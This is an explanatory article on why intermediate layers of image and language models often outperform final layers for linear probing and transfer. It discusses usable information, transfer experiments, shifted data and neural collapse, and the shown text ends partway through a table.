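# Why intermediate layers often give better representations than final layers

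## What it means for one layer to be better than another

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The vector computed for an input at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the pretraining objective. This error is lower when an image classifier predicts the right category or a language model correctly predicts the next piece of text.

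People often reuse a trained network for a second, or downstream, task, such as sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They freeze the network, which means they stop changing its weights, then run their own data through it and train a much smaller model on the representations it produces. They usually take these representations from the final layer, but for many networks and tasks, a layer well before the end gives higher accuracy. The final layer is often the best when the downstream data and task resemble those of pretraining. A better layer is not necessarily one that contains more information, so comparing layers requires another definition of "better".

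### Layers, vectors and the output head

Most current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text and small square patches in an image, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Within a block, an attention module moves information between tokens and a feedforward module processes each token's vector separately. Each module adds its output to the vector it receives, and this running sum is called the residual stream. "Layer" in this literature usually means a whole block, and a layer's representation usually means the residual stream as it leaves the block, though representations can also be read from the modules inside. The final layer's representation is the output of the last block. Only the output head follows, which turns the residual stream into class scores or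 into a probability for every possible next token.

A block puts out one vector per token, but a classifier needs one vector per review or picture, so the token vectors have to be merged, which is called pooling. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared layers across 15 image models and nine language models. They pooled by averaging the vectors of all tokens except special ones, such as the marker for the start of a text. For language models, an alternative is to use only the last token's vector, since in a model that reads from left to right it is the only one that depends on the entire text.

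### Linear probes and layer curves

The standard instrument for comparing layers is the linear probe. It owes its name to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For a representation h, the probe predicts the probabilities of the classes as

softmax(W h + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b holds one offset per class, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which makes them positive, and divides them by their total so that they sum to one. Training picks the W and b that minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the correct class), without changing the network. Alain and Bengio preferred a linear probe to a deeper one because fitting it is a convex problem with no poor local minima, so a difference between two layers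 is unlikely to come from bad luck in the fitting. When the label is a number instead of a class, linear regression serves the same purpose.

One probe per layer, each with its own W and b, gives a score for every layer. Plotted against depth, the scores form a layer curve. Networks differ in length, so authors often put depth on the horizontal axis as a percentage. The gain of layer l over the final layer is

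g(l) = score(l) − score(final)

If the final layer reaches 80% accuracy and layer 14 reaches 83%, the gain of layer 14 is three percentage points. Odonnat and colleagues use this measure with test accuracy and take the maximum over all layers. The maximum can't be negative, because the final layer is one of the candidates. Choosing the best layer and scoring it on the same test data also counts chance variation as gain, so Odonnat and colleagues treat these maxima as upper bounds.

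### More information is not the same as easier to read

Information theory has a theorem that seems to settle everything in favour of early layers. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how far knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Take a label Y, an earlier layer h1, and a later layer h2 that the network computes from h1 alone. The data processing inequality then gives

I(h2; Y) ≤ I(h1; Y)

We probably can't judge a representation only by how much information it contains about Y, because no function of h1 can add information about Y that h1 lacked. By this measure, no representation of a photograph could be better than its pixels, yet linear classifiers often do poorly on raw pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file of the same lion. The dump contains more information, but a person could quickly recognize the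 lion only from the picture.

(Strictly, the inequality binds all of a layer's token vectors taken together. It does not bind their averages, because the network computes the next layer from the separate vectors and not from their mean. A pooled later layer can therefore contain more about the label than a pooled earlier one.)

Lost information, taken literally, does not explain why the final layers of language models sometimes do worse, although the inequality allows for it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard left-to-right transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The output varies so smoothly with the weights that the settings at which two given prompts collide form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and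 so does subsequent training, because gradient descent cannot compress a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The paper also reports billions of collision tests on six language models, none of which found a collision.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors at all positions. It works from left to right, one token at a time. At each position, it adds candidate tokens to the ones already recovered until the resulting vector matches the given vector at that position.

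The guarantee can fail when engineers round the weights to a few bits, or when two vocabulary items share exactly the same starting vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only for inputs made of real tokens, not for arbitrary input vectors. The theorem also rules out only exact equality, and two vectors that differ can still be very hard to tell apart for a given purpose. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that the vectors at all positions together already determine the input text, so the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently. Image classifiers have no comparable guarantee. Alain and Bengio cite reconstruction studies in which the last layers had lost a surprising amount of a picture's detail.

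So a probe's score must track something other than mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the missing quantity. They fix a family V of predictors that the user is able or willing to run. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach when it sees h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that one can reach without seeing anything. The usable information in h about Y is the difference:

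I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the label. If V is the set of linear probes, H_V(Y | h) is by definition the lowest loss a probe can achieve, so apart from sampling error, a plot of cross-entropy by layer is a plot of usable information turned upside down. Sampling error matters when there are few labeled examples. The bound on it that Xu and colleagues prove typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for richer families of functions.

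The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message whose public key is known has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted message has little usable information for a reader with ordinary computing power, so decrypting it increases the usable information. Processing can also reduce usable information by turning a readable form into an unreadable one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation that encodes a label in a highly non-linear form can be high in total information but low in usable information.

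### An example with two signs

Let x1 and x2 each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the label be their product. Suppose an earlier layer holds (x1, x2, x1x2). A linear probe puts all its weight on the third entry and is right every time. Suppose a later layer drops that entry and holds only (x1, x2). No information has gone, since anyone can multiply the two numbers. But a linear probe cannot multiply. To get all four cases right it would need weights w1 and w2 and an offset b for which

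w1 + w2 + b > 0 and −w1 − w2 + b > 0

in the two cases where the product is +1. Adding these gives b > 0. The two cases where the product is −1 require

w1 − w2 + b < 0 and −w1 + w2 + b < 0

and adding these gives b < 0. Three cases out of four is the most that any choice can achieve, for instance with the score x1 + x2 − 1:

| x1 | x2 | Product | x1 + x2 − 1 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1, right |
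| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1, right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1, right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1, wrong |

The later layer has even less usable information than the table suggests. The cross-entropy of a linear probe on (x1, x2) is lowest when both weights and the offset are zero, so the best probe gives each answer a probability of one half on every input. The usable information is therefore zero bits, although the mutual information is one bit. In the earlier layer both are one bit. If the later layer is the final one, a linear probe is at least 25 percentage points more accurate on the earlier layer, and none of that gain is due to information lost between the layers.

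A probe with a hidden layer could compute the product and would score equally well on both layers. Which layer is better therefore always depends on the model that will use the representation, and control experiments are needed to determine how much of a score comes from the representation and how much from the probe. Linear probes remain a sensible default because the small models people train on frozen representations are so often linear.

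### The first layer curves

Alain and Bengio measured how well probes could predict the training classes from each depth of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks and was trained to sort ImageNet photos into 1,000 categories, the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.88 after the third block, 0.57 after the twelfth and 0.31 after the last. The error rose only once between consecutive blocks, from 0.76 to 0.77.

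These probes used features averaged over the image area, so the probe at the input received three numbers and the probe at the last block received 2,048. This difference in width is probably not the main reason the error fell with depth, because it fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

Alain and Bengio call the curve for Inception v3, a second ImageNet classifier, "almost perfectly monotonic". The model's early layers have far too many entries for a probe, so each probe received a random 1,000 of its layer's entries. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this somewhat favours narrower layers, but 13 of the 17 probed layers had more than 100,000 entries.

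They found the regularity surprising because the training loss acts directly only on the last layer and does not require the intermediate layers to be linearly readable. Part of the effect does not depend on training, since computation alone can make information usable. In a small network for handwritten digits with random, untrained weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first non-linear step.

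These curves came from probes that predicted the same categories the networks had trained on, so the natural reading for years, that deeper layers are better, may not hold for other labels. Alain and Bengio noted that one could also fit probes to other labels, but they did not do so in these experiments.

### Three shapes

A rising curve, like that of ResNet-50, suggests that every part of the network helps make the label easier to predict. We would expect this shape when the label is close to the pretraining objective, but it also occurs when the label isn't. For example, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that ImageNet accuracy rose through to the last layers in four image transformers, only one of which was trained on labelled categories.

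A flat curve is harder to interpret. If it is flat and high, either the label was easy to read early on and later layers preserved it, or the test is too easy to show a difference. If it is flat and near chance, either the network discarded the label information before the first probed layer, or no layer encodes it linearly. A steadily rising curve also has a gain of zero, so zero gain doesn't establish that a curve is flat. For example, Odonnat and colleagues measured 99.7% accuracy on a flower dataset at the final layer of DINOv3, a 307-million-parameter image model, and found no better place to read from, which is consistent with either a flat or a rising curve.

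A peaked curve means that the network first made the label easier to read and then made it harder. Skean and colleagues found this shape in language models on 32 text tasks, with the best layer often near the middle. The curve alone doesn't show whether the later layers lost the information about the label or changed its form, as in the example of the two signs. If a richer probe on the final layer recovers the lost accuracy, the information was still there.

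Whether an intermediate layer beats the final one can also depend on the dataset and on further training. Odonnat and colleagues probed one image classifier on four datasets. The final layer performed well on flowers and on ordinary small photographs, but intermediate layers did better on photographs with altered contrast or added speckle. After they trained the whole network further on each dataset, performance rose towards the final layers on all four.

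## Image classifiers on new tasks and shifted data

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how far into an image classifier the layers stay useful for other categories. The first layer of almost any network trained on photographs responds to edges and patches of colour, while the output layer has one unit for each training category. Yosinski and colleagues call features general to the extent that they are also useful for another task, and specific to the extent that they aren't. The same features can therefore be general with respect to a similar task and specific with respect to a distant one.

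### Copying layers from one network to another

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. For every n from 1 to 7, it then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them and added new layers with random weights on top. It trained only the new layers to classify B. A network trained entirely on one half classified 62.5% of held-out images correctly. The paper counted the copied layers as general with respect to B if the network containing them came close to that figure.

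The control network combines the first n layers copied from the B network with later layers retrained on B. Because the task stays the same, any drop in performance comes from splitting the network between layers n and n+1.

| Layers copied and frozen | Loss when copied from the same half | Loss when copied from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | Almost none |
| 3 | Some | Slight, mostly from the cut |
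| 4–5 | Largest | Clear, mostly from the cut |
| 6–7 | Almost none | Clear, mostly from features specific to the old task |

Yosinski and colleagues had not expected the drop in accuracy in the middle of the control networks. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while training together, and training new upper layers could not recover this adjustment with the lower ones held fixed. They call this fragile co-adaptation. The drop disappeared when they kept training the copied layers. Networks that started with layers from A scored 1.6 percentage points above the baseline on average when all their layers were then trained on B.

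Layers transferred less well when the tasks were less similar. When one half of the data contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 when the data was split at random.

These results measure accuracy after the upper layers are retrained, not the accuracy of a linear probe at each layer. Someone who copies two layers still trains six more on hundreds of thousands of images, so copying only a few layers doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas a linear probe at layer two can use only what the first two layers have computed. Co-adaptation probably matters less for a probe, because fitting one doesn't involve relearning the upper layers. Specificity matters in both cases. If labels get easier to read from the features with depth while the features get more specific to the old task, a probe's accuracy on a new task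 should peak before the final layer, and the peak should come earlier when the new task is less similar to the old one.

### Intermediate Layer Classifiers

A downstream task can also keep the old categories and change the pictures. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, studied this case ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data). Their Intermediate Layer Classifier is a linear probe that does the actual classifying, so at test time the network only has to run up to the probed layer. Uselis and Oh used existing networks, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, and compared the best earlier layer with the same kind of classifier at the final layer. (They call the latter the penultimate layer, because they count the output head as the last.)

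They trained a classifier at each layer, trying several learning rates and penalties on the size of the weights, and selected the layer that did best on held-out shifted images. They excluded the final layer from the candidates, so their gain can be negative, unlike the maximum gain that Odonnat and colleagues report.

They tested four kinds of shift:

- **Misleading colour.** In a set of coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, and at test time it predicts nothing.
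- **Changed proportions of groups.** Waterbirds shows land and water birds, mostly against the matching background. CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and very few of its blond celebrities are men. MultiCelebA has several misleading cues at once.
- **Corruption.** CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C are small photographs with added blur, fog, noise and similar damage.
- **Style.** Variants of ImageNet include silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

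For the datasets with groups, the score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still fail on water birds photographed on land.

In the few-shot setting, Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on shifted images. For the datasets with groups, these were held-out images with all groups equally represented. In the zero-shot setting, they trained the classifiers only on the network's own training data. This setting is not strictly zero-shot, since they still needed labelled shifted images to choose the layer.

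| Dataset (ResNets) | Original data, final layer | Original data, best earlier layer | Balanced data, final layer | Balanced data, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

With only the original data, the earlier layer was 8 to 26 percentage points better than the final layer. With all of the balanced data, the gain shrank to between 0.1 and 3.2 points. But with 3% of the balanced data or less, it was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA.

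Results on the other shifts were more mixed. With plenty of shifted examples, the best earlier layer of a ResNet gained 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on CIFAR-10C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100C, but the gains for vision transformers were only 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2. These are upper bounds, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test images in this experiment. They did the same for the ImageNet variants, where the zero-shot gain was about 2 points on silhouettes and conflicting textures and less than 1 on the rest. On unshifted images, the final layer was the best or close to it.

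Earlier ResNet layers have larger outputs, so a classifier trained on them has more weights. To test whether this explained the gain, Uselis and Oh reduced the output of every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 dimensions. On CIFAR-10C, layer 6 of 8 still reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 69.9% at the final layer. They also tried classifiers with a hidden layer of 512 units, which can use information that a linear classifier can't. At the final layer, this raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 71.0%, while a linear classifier two layers earlier reached 75.7%. The additional information available at the earlier layer was therefore either lost by the final layer or hard to extract even with a small non-linear model. A larger probe trained on more data might still recover some of it.

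### Why late layers can be brittle

Pretraining teaches a classifier to use any difference between images that separates the training classes, even if it is unrelated to what the classes mean. We'd expect later layers to amplify such differences and shrink the rest. For example, if water birds usually appear with water in the training images, the layers near the output will amplify features that indicate water. When differences within a class shrink almost to nothing, the result is called neural collapse.

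Amplifying some features over others can hurt a classifier even when no information is lost. Suppose an earlier layer has one entry for the bird's shape and one for the background, each +1 or −1, and later layers multiply the background entry by three and divide the shape entry by three. A linear classifier can undo this with a larger weight on shape. But if training penalises the total absolute size of the weights, as it often did in these experiments, the penalty for using shape is now three times as large as before, and the penalty for using the background is a third as large. With many balanced examples, in which the background doesn't predict the label, the classifier will still learn to use shape. With only a few, or with the original biased examples, it will rely on the background. This would explain why the advantage of earlier layers depends so much on the data available to the probe.

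Uselis and Oh measured a second kind of brittleness. For each group of images, such as blond men, let D(train, test) be the average squared distance between the representation of a training image and that of a test image, and D(train, train) the average among training images. The sensitivity of a layer is then

|1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

Sensitivity is zero if the average distance from new images of blond men to the training images of blond men equals the average distance among those training images. If the first average is 6 and the second is 4, sensitivity is 0.5. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups had much higher sensitivity at the final layer than at intermediate ones. Uselis and Oh suggest that the network may have memorised its few training examples of these groups. If so, the late layers represent those examples differently from new examples of the same group,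 and a probe trained on them learns patterns that don't hold for the new ones. The measurement is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since it only shows that high sensitivity and poor accuracy occur together.

Vision transformers show a similar trend. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat et al., 2026) found that in one trained on ImageNet, the final layers did worse as the shift grew stronger, and the best-performing layer was earlier in the network. But the final layers' sensitivity to shift isn't always a drawback. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the final layer was the most reliable for detecting images from outside the training distribution, and that single intermediate layers brought at best marginal and inconsistent improvements.

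### When a new output head is enough

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where only 240 of 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. They then replaced the output head with a new linear one, fitted to the final layer's representations of about 500 held-out images with all groups equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. On CelebA, the same procedure raised it from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset, because the misleading cue helps with the common groups.

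The final layer evidently still held the information needed to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained without any images of birds against the wrong background. It got 38.4% right in the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its old head had given the background too much weight. Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set didn't help, and on Waterbirds, retraining the last block along with the head lowered worst-group accuracy to 90.7%.

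The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. With the same balanced data, Uselis and Oh also found that the final layer did almost as well as any other on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their large gains from earlier layers on these datasets came when probes were trained on few or no balanced examples, which Kirichenko and colleagues' main method avoids by design.

Accuracy also depends on whether the network has already trained on the images used to fit the new head. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images for CelebA from the network's own training set, worst-group accuracy was only 80.7%. When they removed all blond men from the network's training and used those images only to fit the new head, accuracy rose to 89.0%. The network had trained on less data in the second case, so the improvement is hard to explain unless the final layer represents rare examples it has trained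 on differently from new ones. I think this is the best evidence for the memorisation account, although Kirichenko and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it.

The kind of shift also matters. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted networks to shifted data by retraining one block and freezing the rest. Retraining the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes of the old categories, and the output head for misleading correlations. This pattern suggests which part of the network each shift affects most, although retraining a layer is not the same as reading from it. In Waterbirds, the features are sound but the head weights them badly. Blur and noise distort the features, so a new head cannot repair them. On CIFAR-10C, the earlier layers of a ResNet kept their advantage even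 when shifted data was plentiful.

Coloured digits don't fit this division, since they involve a misleading correlation and yet gave the largest gain of all with plentiful data. This is probably because colour is such a strong cue. When a network can classify digits by colour alone, training puts little pressure on it to preserve their shape through to the final layer. In a similar dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new head reached 93.8% accuracy in the worst group when 80% of the digits in each class shared a colour, but 77.3% when all of them did.

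Someone with a few hundred balanced images and a moderately strong cue can therefore usually keep the final layer. Without such images, there is more to gain from using an earlier layer, but there is also less data for choosing which one, and the best layer varied between datasets even for the same type of corruption. For ResNets, a reasonable guess is the layer just before the final one, which did at least slightly better than the final layer throughout Uselis and Oh's layer-by-layer comparisons. This guess is less safe for transformers, because their transformer results on CIFAR-100C were slightly better at the final layer.

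## Class collapse near the output as an explanation

An image classifier's loss depends only on how well the network separates its training classes. If the label "dog" covers both poodles and beagles, the loss can be just as low when the two breeds have the same representation as when they have different ones. On one account, the layers near the output shrink the differences within each training class, so earlier layers do better on new tasks that need those differences, such as telling the breeds apart.

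### Neural collapse and how to measure it

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers from three families on seven datasets. They kept training long after the networks got almost every training image right. The loss still falls in this phase, because a network can become more confident in answers that are already correct. Meanwhile, the final-layer representations of the training images approach a simple geometric arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. It has four properties:

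1. The representations of all training images in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average over all classes, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C vectors can all be from one another. Three class means form an equilateral triangle.
3. Each class's row of weights in the output head comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
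4. The network ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

To measure the first property, Papyan and colleagues compare the scatter of images around their class means with the scatter of the class means themselves. Later papers call this ratio NC1:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, where h is an image's representation and μ_c is the mean of its class. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes, where μ_G is the overall mean. The symbol † means the pseudo-inverse, which is used to divide by a matrix that has no ordinary inverse. A lower NC1 means more collapse. For example, if two classes have means of +5 and −5 along one axis, and images scatter around them with a variance of 1, then NC1 is (1/25)/2 = 0.02. If the standard deviation falls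 from 1 to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.0002.

NC1 ignores scatter in any direction in which the class means don't differ, because the pseudo-inverse is zero there. Ten class means differ in at most nine dimensions, so in a representation with 512 entries, NC1 ignores scatter in at least 503. This matters for transfer because two breeds of dog could remain far apart in those dimensions while NC1 approached zero. Some studies instead use a ratio of total squared distances, which counts scatter in every direction.

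Collapse increases with depth. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) tracked it in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, using a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call this result preliminary, but later studies of larger networks also found partial collapse in several of the last layers.

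Collapse seems to do little harm to accuracy on the training classes. In 18 of the 21 combinations of network family and dataset that Papyan and colleagues tested, accuracy on new images was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero, though the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points.

### Two breeds in one class

Suppose poodles and beagles are equally common in the class "dog", and an earlier layer separates them along one direction. Along this direction, poodles average +1 and beagles −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The best linear probe predicts "poodle" whenever the value is positive. It classifies a poodle correctly unless the noise is below −1, so it is 84% accurate on poodles and, by symmetry, on beagles.

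A later layer can shrink these numbers in different ways:

| Layer | Breed averages | Noise (standard deviation) | Total variance among dogs | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | ±1 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Later, everything shrunk tenfold | ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 84% |
| Later, breeds shrunk more than noise | ±0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 69% |

Shrinking everything tenfold doesn't change the probe's accuracy, because the probe can make its weight ten times as large. Accuracy depends only on the breed average divided by the noise. The dogs vary more in the layer with the lowest accuracy than in the row above, so that layer isn't the most collapsed. We can't work out how much of the remaining variation is noise by measuring only the total.

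Uniform shrinking can still hurt in practice. A penalty on large weights can prevent a probe trained on few examples from using the breed, as in the example of the birds' shape and background. Stopping the probe's training early can have a similar effect. Limited numerical precision can also erase small differences. Around 10, neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are 1/16 apart, so a difference of 0.01 would be lost. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting can fix the problem with the penalty, but not the low accuracy in the last row, where the signal has shrunk more than the noise.

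### Evidence that collapse makes transfer worse

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained convolutional networks on ImageNet with different losses and regularisers. Many of these gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy. Representations with more widely separated classes did better on ImageNet but were less useful for other datasets when the networks were frozen. The networks differed noticeably only in their last few layers, which is where class collapse should make features less transferable. Fine-tuning the whole network on the new task removed most of the difference between losses.

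Hui and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, using 1,000 images, and saved several checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained the whole network further to recognise all ten digits, using 500 other images. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18, which learned to tell vehicles from animals on 20,000 photographs and then to recognise eight specific categories, such as trucks and frogs, on another 10,000. In both cases, the more collapsed checkpoints led to lower accuracy on the new task.

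They also describe what complete collapse would imply. Suppose a network sorts ten categories into two groups of five, and the representation of every new image lands exactly on one of two points. No classifier could then use these representations to tell the five categories in a group apart, so accuracy on all ten could not exceed 20%. But none of the networks they trained came close to complete collapse on new images. The representations of a class's training images often shrank almost to a point, while those of its test images still varied considerably. A frozen network's representations of new data are therefore only partly collapsed.

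This experiment is weaker evidence about probes than about pretraining, because Hui and colleagues retrained the entire network and left out their linear-probe results, which were much worse. Their more collapsed checkpoints had also trained for longer, so something else that changes during training, such as the size of the weights, could have made them poorer starting points.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, offer a version of the hypothesis that directly concerns depth. They found that sufficiently deep image classifiers split into two parts. The earlier layers make the training classes linearly separable. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the representations further. This has little effect on accuracy for those classes but makes the representations less useful for data unlike the training data. The tunnel's length depends on the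 network's size relative to the difficulty of its task, which would explain why some classifiers have many layers past their best one and others have few or none. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, for instance, had no long tunnel, since its probe error kept falling up to the last block.

### When the more collapsed layer wins

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse is what makes representations transfer. They use a measure that compares two classes at a time:

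V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class means)

They randomly split the 100 categories of a dataset of small photographs, trained a 28-layer residual network on some of them and kept 20 for testing. Each test task had five new categories with five labelled images each. They fitted a linear classifier by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The top layer gave better accuracy than the layer below it and was also more collapsed, on both the training categories and the new ones.

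New categories can collapse because much of what varies within one category, such as lighting or pose, also varies within others. A network that has learned to shrink this variation for 60 categories of object will probably shrink it for a new one too. In the dog example, the noise shrinks faster than the signal. If the averages went from ±1 to ±0.5 while the noise fell from 1 to 0.25, the probe's accuracy would rise from 84% to 98%.

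Galanti and colleagues support this with a proof that treats the training categories as random draws from a larger population of categories. As their number grows, the average V for new categories can't exceed the average for the training ones by much, provided that the network keeps the class means apart. They also bound the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. With k classes and n examples of each, its expected error is at most

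16(k − 1) × V × (1 + 1/n)

For five classes and five examples, this is 76.8 × V, which guarantees an error below 100% only if V is below about 0.013. In most of their experiments, V was considerably higher on new categories than on training ones. The theorem therefore helps explain why collapse can be useful more than it predicts the accuracies they measured. (They prove much tighter bounds for normally distributed representations.)

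Their own experiments also separate collapse on the training categories from collapse on new ones. Lower learning rates produced more collapse on the training categories but less on the new ones, and accuracy on the new ones was generally worse. When the model was trained on more categories, those categories collapsed less, the new ones collapsed more, and accuracy on the new ones rose. So even in these experiments, stronger collapse during pretraining didn't reliably mean better transfer.

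The layer comparison used only one network and one dataset, and the new categories were of the same general kind as the old ones. Shrinking irrelevant variation should also help most in a task like this one, with 25 labelled images, because the probe has too little data to learn which variation to ignore.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether finer categories disappear. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network to predict only the pair. After training had converged and the representations of each pair appeared to have collapsed, they ran an unsupervised clustering algorithm on the representations. The labels they reconstructed from the clusters for the ten original categories reached 93% accuracy on test images, almost as high as with ordinary training on all ten. Complete collapse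 would have limited accuracy to 50%.

The variation that survived was small but far from random, as in the row of the table where everything shrinks tenfold. This is strong evidence that collapse doesn't necessarily erase subclasses, but it doesn't show that every distinction survives equally well. Many of the ten categories look very different, whereas two breeds of dog may differ only in details.

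### Collapse onto the old classes and onto the new ones

In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured NC1 with the labels of the pretraining data and with those of the downstream task. With downstream labels, more collapse went with higher linear-probe accuracy, both across networks with different pretraining and across the layers of a single network. In a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer, the relationship between a layer's NC1 on CIFAR-10 and its probe accuracy was almost linear, regardless of the layer's depth.

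This is close to true by definition, so it does little to defend collapse. A low NC1 on the downstream labels means that each downstream class forms a tight cluster, well away from the others, which a linear probe can easily separate. It describes a good layer but doesn't explain how pretraining produced it.

When collapse was measured on the pretraining labels, the relationship was reversed, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training, then probed them on CIFAR-10. Less collapse on CIFAR-100 was associated with better transfer until NC1 reached about 1, where the trend stopped. In another set of experiments, the trend continued past an NC1 of 2. It must stop at some point, because an untrained network has plenty of variation within classes and very little separation between them.

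Further training on the downstream task makes the representations collapse onto the new classes. When Li and colleagues retrained an entire ImageNet ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, NC1 on the CIFAR-100 labels fell from 18.4 to 0.06, while accuracy rose to 79.6%, from 65.4% with a linear probe. This fits Odonnat and colleagues' finding that further training made the final layers the best ones. But on a dataset of pet breeds, the same procedure reduced NC1 from 1.49 to 0.12 and accuracy from 90.9% to 86.3%. Li and colleagues measured NC1 on the training images, and new images won't necessarily land in the tight clusters those images form, so the drop in accuracy is probably due to overfitting.

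The results that seem to conflict mostly come from different tasks. Hui and colleagues tested whether networks could divide the training classes into finer ones, which should be harder when variation within classes is lost. Galanti and colleagues tested networks on new classes similar to the training classes, where much of that variation is a nuisance.

### Experiments that control collapse

Most of these studies observed how much networks happened to collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to set the amount. They inserted a small two-layer module, called a projection head, between the main network and the output head. In the main network they discouraged collapse by adding a term to the loss:

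−average of log(distance from each representation to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

The researchers scaled all representations to length one, then applied a loss term that grows without limit as two representations approach each other, so training keeps them spread out. In the projection head, they encouraged collapse by fixing the weights in advance, using the same symmetrical geometry that class means approach in neural collapse.

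The researchers trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet categories and fitted probes before and after the projection head. The last column of the table shows the average over eight other datasets, including ones of birds, aircraft and flowers.

| Network | Probed layer | NC1 | Error on training categories | Error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Before the head | 2.175 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
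| VGG17 | After the head | 0.393 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
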